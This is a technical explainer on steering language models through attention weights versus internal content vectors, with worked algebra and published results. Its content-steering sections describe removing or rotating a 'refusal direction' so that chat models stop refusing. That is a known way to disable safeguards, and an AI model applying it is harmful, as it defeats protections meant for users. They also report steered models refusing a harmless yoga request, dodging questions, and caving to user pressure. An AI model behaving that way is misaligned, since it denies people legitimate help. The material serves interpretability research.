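# Steering what a model attends to versus steering what it says

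## How an attention head selects information and what it writes

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Training determines most of its behaviour by setting billions of numerical weights. Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can also change its behaviour without changing the weights, by altering some of the intermediate numbers as the model computes them. Researchers call this steering. They use it to make a model answer truthfully more often, to change how often it refuses requests, or to stop it from agreeing with users who are wrong.

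Nearly all of these models are transformers, which use attention heads to copy information from one place in the text to another. Attention steering changes where a head copies from by changing how much weight each part of the input gets. Content steering changes the information the model carries and stores.

Here, "what a model says" means information written to vectors inside the model, which users never see. Content steering changes these vectors, and the rest of the network computes from the changed state. The visible text comes out only after dozens of layers, so steering affects it indirectly rather than inserting a phrase into the answer.

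### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, from a few hundred in small models up to tens of thousands in large ones. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, with several heads that run in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token position separately.

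Both parts compute a result from the vector they receive and add it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. They describe every component as "reading" from it with one matrix and "writing" to it with another, which are convenient names for multiplication and addition. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

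Since an MLP works on one position at a time, only attention heads carry information between positions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces this movement in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Given the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continues with "Austin". In the trace, one step moves information about "state" to the position of "containing", and a later step matches "containing" with "Dallas". The tracing works because the stream is a sum that one can split into the contributions of each head and MLP, and then look for the ones that caused a later head to attend where it did.

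### The attention equation

Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, explain attention by comparing it to a dictionary lookup. An ordinary dictionary stores pairs of keys and values, and a lookup returns the value whose key equals the query. An attention head compares its query with every key and returns an average of all the values, weighted by how well each value's key matches the query.

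A head computes all three vectors from the residual stream, with a separate trained matrix for each. Take one position in the text, the one the head is about to write to, and call its query q. Every token j up to that position has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. (The model masks out later tokens.) The head then does this:

score: sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

weight: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

output: Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, often 64 or 128. The middle line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights that are positive and sum to one. The output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights. The output matrix then converts this average into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

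An attention head uses queries and keys only to compute its attention weights, and values and the output matrix only to compute what it carries across from the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and describe the choice of tokens as "completely separable" from what the head reads and writes. They studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and set normalization aside, but much larger models use the same equation with some amendments described below. The distinction between attention steering and content steering depends on this separation, which is weakened by the fact that both circuits take their input from the same residual stream.

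The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number c to every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c), which cancels. Franco and colleagues base their tracing method on this property, so a component gets credit for a head's attention to a token only if it raised that token's score relative to the competing tokens.

### Adding a vector to queries, values or keys

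A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's internal state. It is usually the average state over examples that show some behaviour minus the average over examples that do not. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) steers truthfulness and several other behaviours this way in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and works out algebraically what happens when the vector is added inside an attention head at every token position.

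Begin with the query. Replace q by q + λr, where r is the steering vector and λ its strength. The score of token j becomes sⱼ + λ r · kⱼ / √d. For any two tokens i and j the softmax denominator is the same, so it drops out of the ratio of their weights, which leaves

new aᵢ / new aⱼ = (aᵢ / aⱼ) × exp(λ r · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d).

So the ratio changes exponentially with the strength λ. Weight shifts toward tokens whose keys have larger products with r. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) state in *Don't Lose Focus* that the weights stay the same if and only if r has the same product with every key.

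Adding a vector u to every value changes the head's output to Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ + u), which is the old output plus u times the sum of the weights. Because the weights sum to one, the output moves by exactly u, whatever the text is and wherever the head attends. The weights stay the same.

Adding the same vector c to every key does not change the attention weights. It adds q · c / √d to each score, which depends on the query but is the same for every token j, so the softmax cancels it. The key shift still has no effect when the queries are steered too, because the extra term λ r · c / √d is also the same for every token.

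Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) tested this on trained networks in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. Many transformers include such constant vectors as learned bias terms on the queries, keys and values. The researchers replaced these terms with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, and compared the final internal states on 100 sentences from Wikipedia. In two sizes of RoBERTa and two of BART, both older language models, replacing the key bias changed no entry by more than about 0.0001, which they attributed to rounding error. Replacing the query or value bias changed entries by up to 100. On a binary sentiment task, RoBERTa-large kept its accuracy of 96.4 percent with random key biases, but fell to 70.1 percent with random query biases and to 49.1 percent, about chance, with random value biases.

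RoBERTa and BART mark word order by adding position vectors at the input. Most current models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position before computing their score. The formula in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) shows that the score then depends on how far apart the two positions are. 苏剑林 (2023), first author (as Jianlin Su) of the paper that introduced the encoding, explained in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term* that a vector added to the keys before rotation is rotated with them, by a different angle at each position. Its contribution to the score therefore varies from token to token and no longer cancels. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that under rotary encoding even identical keys get unequal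 weights. This applies to a constant added vector, which acts as an identical key at every position.

The result that steering the keys has no effect is exact only when the vector is added after the rotation. Torop and colleagues leave the rotary encoding out of their derivation and say that minor modifications would cover it. That seems right for queries, where rotated keys replace plain ones and the same steering vector then favours somewhat different tokens depending on how far back they are. For keys the change is larger, because steering before the rotation has an effect that depends on position.

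A blunter way to move attention is to add a number b to the scores of chosen tokens, without using a vector. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) interprets this score bias as a positive gate that multiplies a token's attention weight by exp(b) before normalization, equally for every query of the head. In that paper, the network learns b from each token's own representation, but the same interpretation applies when a person sets b by hand. In practice, a score bias selects tokens by position (such as the forty tokens of the user's instruction), while a query vector selects them by the features their keys encode.

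### Two tokens, worked through

Suppose a head can read only two tokens, A and B, and their scores are equal. A has value (1, 0) and B has value (0, 1). Each token gets a weight of one half, so the output is (0.5, 0.5).

Adding a score bias of ln 4 to A quadruples its weight before normalization, so the normalized weights become 4/5 and 1/5, and the output moves to (0.8, 0.2). B's normalized weight falls by the same amount that A's rises.

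If we instead remove the bias and add the vector (0, 0.3) to both values, the weights stay at one half and the output moves to (0.5, 0.8). The second component increases without the first decreasing.

The two interventions differ more at higher strengths. Doubling the score bias to 2 ln 4 makes the ratio 16 to 1 and the output about (0.94, 0.06), and tripling it gives about (0.98, 0.02). The output approaches A's own value but never passes it. Adding the value vector at double and triple strength gives (0.5, 1.1) and (0.5, 1.4), and the output keeps growing as the strength increases. The algebra of a single head doesn't show whether the rest of the network can still use such an output.

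Suppose instead that A and B both have the value (1, 0). The output starts at (1, 0), and with the bias of ln 4 it is still 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 0) = (1, 0). The weights shift as much as they did in the previous example, but the output doesn't change. The value vector still changes the output, to (1, 0.3). So a large change in an attention map is not by itself evidence that the model's behaviour will change. That depends on whether the tokens that gained weight have different values from the tokens that lost it.

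The example assumes that the value vector is added to every token the head reads. If (0, 0.3) is added to A alone, the output gains only A's share of it, which is 0.15 at equal weights and 0.24 with the bias in place. The vector's effect on the output then depends on the attention weights. Likewise, a vector added to A's key alone no longer cancels, and it biases A's score by an amount that depends on the query.

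### What reweighting can produce

In the example with distinct values, every output that reweighting can produce lies on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). With more tokens, the outputs lie within the convex hull of the value vectors, a solid figure whose corners are value vectors. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) pointed out that a head's output can never leave this hull, and treated this as a defect of the design. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) adds that the attainable outputs fill the hull completely, under a mild condition on which weights the head can reach. Changing a value vector can move the output outside the original hull. The output (0.5, 0.8), for example, lies off the line, so no score bias could have produced it.

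Attention steering can only change how a single head mixes information already in the context, while content steering can add information that no token there supplied. For example, if a prompt contains no instruction to be candid, changing the head's attention weights can't supply one.

*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) describes two further consequences. Averaging can shrink the spread of the values but never enlarge it, and the output can never be longer than the longest value vector. A head also cannot easily output zero. With the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shortest output any weighting can give is (0.5, 0.5). A head can produce an output near zero only if one of its tokens has a value close to zero or several values happen to cancel.

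This limit has two qualifications. First, "already in context" covers more than the words on the page. The value at a token comes from the residual stream at that position, which by the middle layers also holds what earlier MLPs and heads have written, possibly including facts the model learned in training. Second, the limit applies to one head at one step. *Settling* (2026) cautions against extending it to a whole transformer, because later nonlinear layers can turn an internal mixture into something that is not a mixture. A modest shift in an early head's attention weights can lead to a completely different sentence. Attention steering still cannot write a chosen vector directly and has to work through information that is already there.

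### Where current models depart from the equation

Few models in use today run the textbook equation unaltered, and some of the changes matter for anyone who reads a steering result.

Gemma 2, which appears in many steering experiments, applies a soft cap to every attention score. The cap replaces a score s with 50 × tanh(s/50), which keeps it between −50 and 50 (*Gemma 2*, 2024). Scores of 0 and 10 become 0 and 9.9. If 20 is added to both before the cap, they become 19.0 and 26.9, and the gap shrinks to 7.9. Adding the same amount to both scores therefore changes the attention weights, which it would not do without the cap. The distortion is negligible when scores are only a few units, and adding the score bias after the cap avoids it.

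*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing the cap with a normalization that scales queries and keys to a standard size before they are compared. A steering vector added to the query after normalization follows the exponential rule. If the vector is added before normalization, it mostly changes the query's direction rather than its length, and making it stronger has almost no further effect once the query points along it. Two "query steering" experiments can therefore produce qualitatively different effects depending on whether they add the vector before or after normalization.

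Another change relaxes the rule that the weights sum to one. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and MiMo-V2-Flash both add a learned term to the softmax denominator, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports. The term acts as a sink, like an extra token that absorbs attention but adds nothing to the output. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes that this lets a head reduce the overall size of its output. If a sink with an equal score is added to the two-token example, each of the three gets a third of the attention. The output shrinks to (0.33, 0.33), and the value vector (0, 0.3) now adds only 0.2. Uniform shifts also stop cancelling, and *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that in GPT-OSS, adding the same bias to all real tokens but not to the sink moves attention between the sink and the text. With ln 4 added to the scores of both A and B, the sink's share drops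 from a third to a ninth and the output grows to (0.44, 0.44).

Many models also share keys and values between heads to save memory. In grouped-query attention, which *Sparse Query Attention (SQA)* (2025) calls a standard in modern language models, several query heads use one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has four query heads per set. A vector added to a shared value reaches all four heads, and each passes it through its own part of the output matrix, so one addition results in four different writes. The larger Gemma 4 models also reuse keys as values in their global attention layers, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). A vector added to that shared quantity changes the content and may also change the attention weights, since rotary encoding and normalization both disrupt the cancellation for keys. How cleanly the sites separate therefore depends partly on the model's architecture.

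### Where each intervention acts

In the standard attention equation, adding u to every value gives the same result as adding u to the head's output. If an experiment finds that one method works better than the other, the difference must come from the choice of vector, strength or heads, or from the sharing of values between heads.

Steering attention and steering content are hardest to separate in the residual stream. Adding a vector there counts as content steering because it directly changes stored information, but Luo and colleagues point out that it also alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs. A narrower variant adds the vector only to the input of the attention heads, after normalization. Torop and colleagues prove that, for average-difference vectors, this is equivalent to steering the queries and values together at the same strength. The proof requires the key part to cancel.

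The table sorts the sites by the effect of a change within the head where it is made. A change at any of these sites can also alter what later heads attend to, because the head's output goes into the residual stream, from which later heads compute their queries and keys.

| Site of the change | Immediate effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Score bias on chosen tokens | Multiplies their shares by exp(b) before normalization | Attention |
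| Query | Changes ratios between weights exponentially, in favour of tokens whose keys match the vector | Attention |
| Key, same vector at every token | None if added after rotation; a position-dependent shift of weights if added before | Neither, or attention |
| Value, same vector at every token | Adds the vector to the head's output and leaves the weights alone | Content |
| Head output | Adds the vector to the head's output and leaves the weights alone | Content |
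| Attention input | Changes queries, keys and values of every head in the layer | Both |
| Residual stream | Changes queries, keys and values in later layers, and the input to their MLPs | Both |

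## The case for steering content

Content steering assumes that a behaviour such as refusing a request, or a concept such as truth, corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state, and that the further the state lies along that direction, the more strongly the model shows the behaviour. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces this idea to word embeddings, the vectors that older language software assigned to single words. Researchers working with these embeddings first found that adding and subtracting vectors tracked meaning. If the assumption is right, the direct way to change a behaviour is to move the state along its direction, whereas a prompt can only lead the model to compute that state itself.

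*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gave a reason to think that a model often already has the useful information. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta. The probes were right about 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a probe that guesses scores 50 percent, but the gap suggested that the model holds information it doesn't use in its answers. To address this, the researchers pushed the internal state in the truthful direction while the model was writing.

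### Building and adding a vector

The usual recipe is a difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and ran them through a chat model. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the few formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. For each layer and position they then computed

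r = (mean state on harmful instructions) − (mean state on harmless instructions).

Averaging cancels whatever varies from prompt to prompt, such as topic and wording, and leaves what differs systematically between the two sets. This includes unintended differences, so the sets have to match in other respects. The averaging produces one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else.

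Steering added the vector r to each state x at the chosen layer, at every token position. This moved the average harmless state to where the average harmful state had been. When Gemma 7B was steered this way and asked for three benefits of yoga, it declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

No theory predicts which layer will work. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used the same method on three newer models, and the best vectors came from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B.

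### Removing a direction

Removal uses r̂, the vector r scaled to length one, and subtracts from each state its own component along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

Suppose states have two entries, the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Then r is (2, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Adding r moves a harmless state (1, 4) to (3, 4). Removing the direction moves both that harmless state and a harmful state (3, 4) to (0, 4). Addition preserves the differences between states because it shifts them all equally, while removal erases their differences along r̂ and has no strength to tune. Removal also sets the first entry to 0, which may not be the neutral value, since the harmless average there is 1.

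Arditi and colleagues added the vector at one layer but removed its direction, r̂, at every layer and position, because a later component could otherwise write it back. Editing the weights once so that no component can write along r̂ has the same effect as this removal. Addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and removal tests whether the behaviour needs it. Both were true across 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

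Later work has qualified the "single direction" of their title. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing (both reviewed in *Minionese*, 2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using three methods on each, and the refusal direction differed by method. A vector extracted from one version of a model may therefore work poorly on the next.

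Researchers now also train steering vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of trained vector with the difference of means and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the vectors acted through largely the same parts of the network. The researchers could also set 85 to 96 percent of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. The practical claim has therefore held up better than the theoretical one, since many directions can produce refusal and the difference of means is an easy one to find.

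### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues steered single attention heads instead of the residual stream. They took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, labelled true or false, from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded every head's output at the last token, before the output matrix. They then trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many heads scored near chance, but the best, in layer 14, reached 83.3 percent.

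They ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top 48 of the model's 1,024. At each of those heads, for every token the model generated, they added

α σ θ

to the output. Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and α is a strength shared by all the heads. They settled on α = 15. Fifteen standard deviations takes a head's output far outside its usual range. Because the addition is the same for every input, one can store it in the layer's bias terms and run the steered model at no extra cost.

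The probes were useful for selecting which heads to steer, but their weights made poor steering directions. On a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, the unsteered model got 30.5 percent. Steering along the probe weights raised this to 34.8 percent, while steering along the difference of means raised it to 42.3 percent. Steering all the heads instead of just the selected ones raised it to only 35.4 percent.

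### Multiplying and rotating instead of adding

Additive steering shifts every state by the same amount, regardless of what the state already contains. Other methods multiply the existing content, so they change its gain.

In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) learned one number for each layer and token position and used it to strengthen, weaken or reverse the vector there. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, this requires learning 912 numbers, while a separate steering vector at each location would require 1,459,200. Scaling worked about as well as adding vectors on two artificial tasks, such as choosing between a true capital and a false one given in the prompt, though the models were small and old and the tasks were simple.

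*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scales individual entries of activation vectors, at most 100 in the whole model. The method picks entries that are consistently higher or lower for good answers than for matched bad ones, and multiplies each by a factor that grows with its consistency. On Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy over five reasoning and arithmetic tests was 78.2 percent without steering, 81.2 with Inference-Time Intervention, 81.1 with a difference-of-means vector in the residual stream, and 84.0 with this method. Part of that lead comes from choosing entries well. Adding a fixed amount to the same entries instead of multiplying them gave 82.1 percent, so about two points came from the multiplication.

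Rotation starts from a fact about normalization. Before each attention and MLP part, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so these parts receive its direction and lose its length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, therefore change only the direction. They fix a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors: b₁, the refusal direction, and b₂, which captures how that direction drifts from layer to layer. If p is the part of the state x that lies in the plane, the steered state is

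x′ = x − p + |p| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

The state keeps its length, and everything outside the plane is unchanged. Adding a vector and then normalizing also amounts to rotating the state toward that vector, and removing a direction amounts to rotating the state to 90 degrees from it, though the plane differs for each input. Vu and Nguyen rotated the states of six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters through a full circle in 10-degree steps, and the models went from refusing to complying and back. Gemma 2 9B responded least. *Selective Steering* (2026) applies the rotation only at selected layers.

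Scaling and rotation, like attention steering but unlike addition, can only work with what the state already contains. Multiplying a zero entry leaves it at zero, and the rotation does nothing if p is zero.

### What content steering offers

The first claimed advantage is that the prompt needs no instruction. The vector steers the model instead, and an operator can turn its strength up or down without retraining. The second is that the method needs little data. Li and colleagues found useful heads and directions with as few as 40 examples, and the refusal recipe uses 256 instructions.

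The third is that the effect does not depend on the relevant words being in the text, which follows from the algebra of a single head. The request about yoga contained nothing that called for a refusal, but adding the vector made the model refuse anyway.

The first advantage matters less when an instruction works better than steering, as it often does. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues on Gemma 2 models, in which prompting beat every steering method that acts on internal states. Steering then matters mainly where nobody can rely on the prompt.

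### Effects that vary by input and task

Steering that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested difference-of-means vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one trait of an assistant's behaviour or personality. They built each vector from 250 examples, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the intended answer on 500 other questions. The preference moved toward that answer on average, but moved away from it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 percent in the best set to 50 percent in the worst.

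Rewording the training prompts didn't fix this. Seven prompt formats gave vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the vectors all performed about equally well. Success depended on the behaviour being steered. Each training pair has its own difference between the two states, and the averaged vector worked only when those differences pointed the same way. Braun's thesis concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly.

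This was one model from 2023, tested at one layer on multiple-choice questions, but the problem is broader. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse. Only some of the methods resemble the vectors described here, so the study counts more against reporting results from a few models than against difference-of-means steering.

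Defenders can reply that we can predict which behaviours steering will change unreliably. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well the model's output matrix separates a concept in its internal state, across 24 families of concepts. That measure correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with how far steering could move the model's answers, so checking it first can help avoid cases where steering is likely to fail. But the check doesn't work for every kind of vector. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving antonyms, and found that they could work even where the output matrix revealed no correct answer at any layer. The safest test is still to try the vector on held-out examples.

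### Signals that a probe detects and steering cannot use

A probe that separates true from false statements almost perfectly may still give a useless steering vector, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose two classes have means that differ by (1, 1), but within each class the first entry has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. The best linear detector gives the noisier entry less weight and points along (0.25, 1), but steering a state from one class to the other requires moving it by (1, 1).

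Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for steering it, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a continuous range of directions from the noise-adjusted detector to the plain difference of means. They compared these directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that none could steer better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For sentiment, a direction partway along the range steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the difference of means, but that gain shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched, so the plain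 difference remains a sensible default.

Some failures blamed on steering are failures of probe directions. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when Gemma 3 4B gives up a correct answer under pressure from the user. Probes on the residual stream reached 99.6 percent accuracy, but steering there worked poorly, while steering a few attention heads worked better. They always steered along probe weights, so their results don't show how well a difference of means would have worked in the residual stream.

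Liu's result is harder to explain away. He studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in at least 60 percent of sampled attempts but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6 percent accuracy. He then tried 29 steering set-ups, including differences of means, on 1,273 questions, and the model's accuracy did not change. The same code did steer refusal, which makes a programming error unlikely. The probe's confidence on a question was uncorrelated with steering's effect on that question (a correlation of −0.002).

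The signal was weak, since always guessing the more common class would score 66.7 percent. It was also entangled with other things, as about 88 percent of the failure vector overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Another, simpler obstacle is probably that a fixed vector adds the same content to every input. That suits refusal, where the desired act is much the same each time, but the right diagnosis changes from one question to the next, so no single vector can supply it.

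### Strength and fluency

Strong steering vectors can make a model's text incoherent. When Genadi and colleagues steered one MLP layer of Llama 3.2 3B, 51.8 percent of its first answers were correct, the same as without steering. When they steered four layers, the figure fell to 41.5 percent, and some answers dissolved into strings like "Einstein, but Einstein...". Steering can also make answers less useful while leaving them fluent. As Li and colleagues strengthened their truthful vector, LLaMA-7B more often answered "I have no comment", which is never false but rarely helpful.

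One remedy is to limit the size of the steering vectors. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) clips them and scales them layer by layer, and reports stable behaviour in Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Scaling by layer makes sense because the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so a strength that overwhelms an early layer may have little effect on a late one.

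Rotation avoids that problem by keeping the length fixed, but it doesn't guarantee fluent text. In Vu and Nguyen's tests, the models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle, while the two 3-billion-parameter models produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Rotating only the states that already pointed toward refusal made the output much steadier. Even so, Qwen2.5 3B lost accuracy on general benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees, which Vu and Nguyen attribute to other features that lie in the same plane as refusal.

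## The case for steering attention

When a model fails to follow an instruction, that instruction is often already in the prompt. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) told Qwen2.5 7B, among other instructions, to use the word "blue" and not to discuss investments, then asked it about investments. The model brought up Bitcoin and Ethereum, and it gave the instructions little attention. When the researchers raised the instructions' share of attention, the model used "blue" and did not discuss investments.

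The case for steering attention is that models often fail by underweighting the right instruction or evidence when it is already in the context. Shifting the attention weights would then be enough to correct the failure, without finding a vector for the behaviour.

Results on long documents also support steering attention. Models tend to find an answer near the start or end of a long context but miss one in the middle. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which held the answer. Emphasizing only the middle passages raised accuracy there so much that it became the highest instead of the lowest. Emphasizing all 30 did little for accuracy in the middle, which would be expected if the softmax responds only to differences between scores.

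Steering attention may also disturb the model less than steering content. A head with shifted weights still outputs an average of the values it was already reading, whereas a strong steering vector can push the model's internal state into a region it never reached in training. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) offers this as a hypothesis for why content steering damages fluency. The hypothesis is plausible, but a head that puts nearly all its weight on one sentence also gives the layers above it unusual input.

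### Three ways to bias the scores

PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost all begin with a set of tokens to emphasize, normally the written instruction. Let p be the share of a head's attention that these tokens hold together. Each method adds a bias to some of the scores, which multiplies the instruction's weight by a factor f relative to everything else. After normalization its share becomes

p′ = f p / (f p + 1 − p).

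The methods differ in how they set f and in which heads they steer.

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces PASTA, which multiplies the weight of every token outside the instruction by a small number α and renormalizes. This is the same as adding ln α to those tokens' scores, so f = 1/α. The researchers set α to 0.01, so f = 100, and steered only selected heads. They chose these by steering each head alone on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and keeping the heads that ranked near the top on every task. In LLaMA-7B, steering 50 to 100 heads worked best.

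SpotLight, the method of Venkateswaran and Contractor, steers every head toward a target share t of attention for the instruction. At each query position, it compares the instruction's current share p with t. If p is below t, it adds ln(t/p) to the instruction's scores, which multiplies the instruction's weight before normalization by f = t/p. Otherwise, f is 1 and the scores don't change. The new share is slightly below t because raising the instruction's weight also raises the total that the softmax divides by.

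InstABoost, from Guardieiro and colleagues, adds a constant B to the instruction's attention scores in every head of every layer, so f = e^B. They tuned f between 1 and 20.

All three preserve the relative weights of tokens within the instruction and within the rest of the prompt. If the model gave one instruction twice the weight of another before, it still does afterwards.

### An instruction with 5 percent of the attention

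Suppose the instruction holds 5 percent of a head's attention. With PASTA, f is 100 and the share becomes 5 / (5 + 0.95), or 84 percent. With SpotLight and a target of 10 percent, f is 2 and the share becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95), or 9.5 percent. With InstABoost and B = 2.3, f is 10 and the share becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or 34 percent.

The rules diverge further across heads, since some heads ignore the instruction almost completely and others already attend to it.

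| Instruction's share before | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, target 10% | SpotLight, target 30% | InstABoost, B = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 23% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 84% | 9.5% | 24% | 34% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 40% | 87% |

With a target of 30 percent, SpotLight multiplies the instruction's weight by 300 in a head that gave it almost no attention and by 6 in a head that gave it 5 percent, which brings the two heads to nearly the same level. InstABoost barely changes the first head and has its largest effect on heads that already attended to the instruction.

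The table also helps explain a conflict in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that steering all of LLaMA-7B's heads made it worse at producing valid JSON, a structured data format, than no steering at all. But Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering all heads in Llama 3.1 8B worked better than steering single heads or layers. The models and tasks differ, and so does how strongly the methods steer. In the 5 percent head, PASTA leaves the rest of the prompt with 16 percent of the attention, while SpotLight at its usual target leaves it with more than 90 percent.

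Both methods improved on plain prompting in their own papers' tests. When told to answer in JSON, LLaMA-7B did so 60.0 percent of the time without steering, 84.9 percent with three worked examples in the prompt, and 96.6 percent with PASTA. SpotLight's main test used instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, on seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose for all seven, from 42 to 51 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49 to 55 percent for Qwen2.5 72B. Steering did not improve how well models followed instructions to be helpful or supportive, perhaps because a model can attend closely to such an instruction and still be unable to carry it out.

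### Editing keys before the scores exist

Fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores the full table of attention weights, so a method that edits the table has to give up that speed. SEKA, by Li, Niu and colleagues, instead edits the keys of the emphasized tokens, so the fast software can still compute the scores.

To find out how to edit them, the researchers paired passages with a relevant question or an irrelevant one and recorded the keys in each case. In some heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, a token's key shifted consistently when the question became relevant. For each such head they computed two projection matrices. P₊ keeps the directions most associated with relevance, and P₋ keeps those least associated with irrelevance. The new key is

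k′ = k + ½ (g₊ P₊ k + g₋ P₋ k),

where g₊ and g₋ set the strength. The score of token j becomes

s′ⱼ = sⱼ + q · (g₊ P₊ kⱼ + g₋ P₋ kⱼ) / (2√d).

The added term biases the attention score by an amount that depends on both the query and the token. The score of a word in the emphasized text can rise a lot for one query and fall slightly for another. Adding a vector to the queries would also change these scores.

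The tests of SEKA used Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 and 12 billion. In one task, the prompt gives an outdated fact and then a new one, and the model should prefer the new one. Qwen3 8B gave the new fact the higher probability in 39 percent of cases. Putting double asterisks around the new fact raised this to 56 percent, while PASTA raised it to 93 percent and SEKA to 99 percent. On prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a 0.55-second run, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds.

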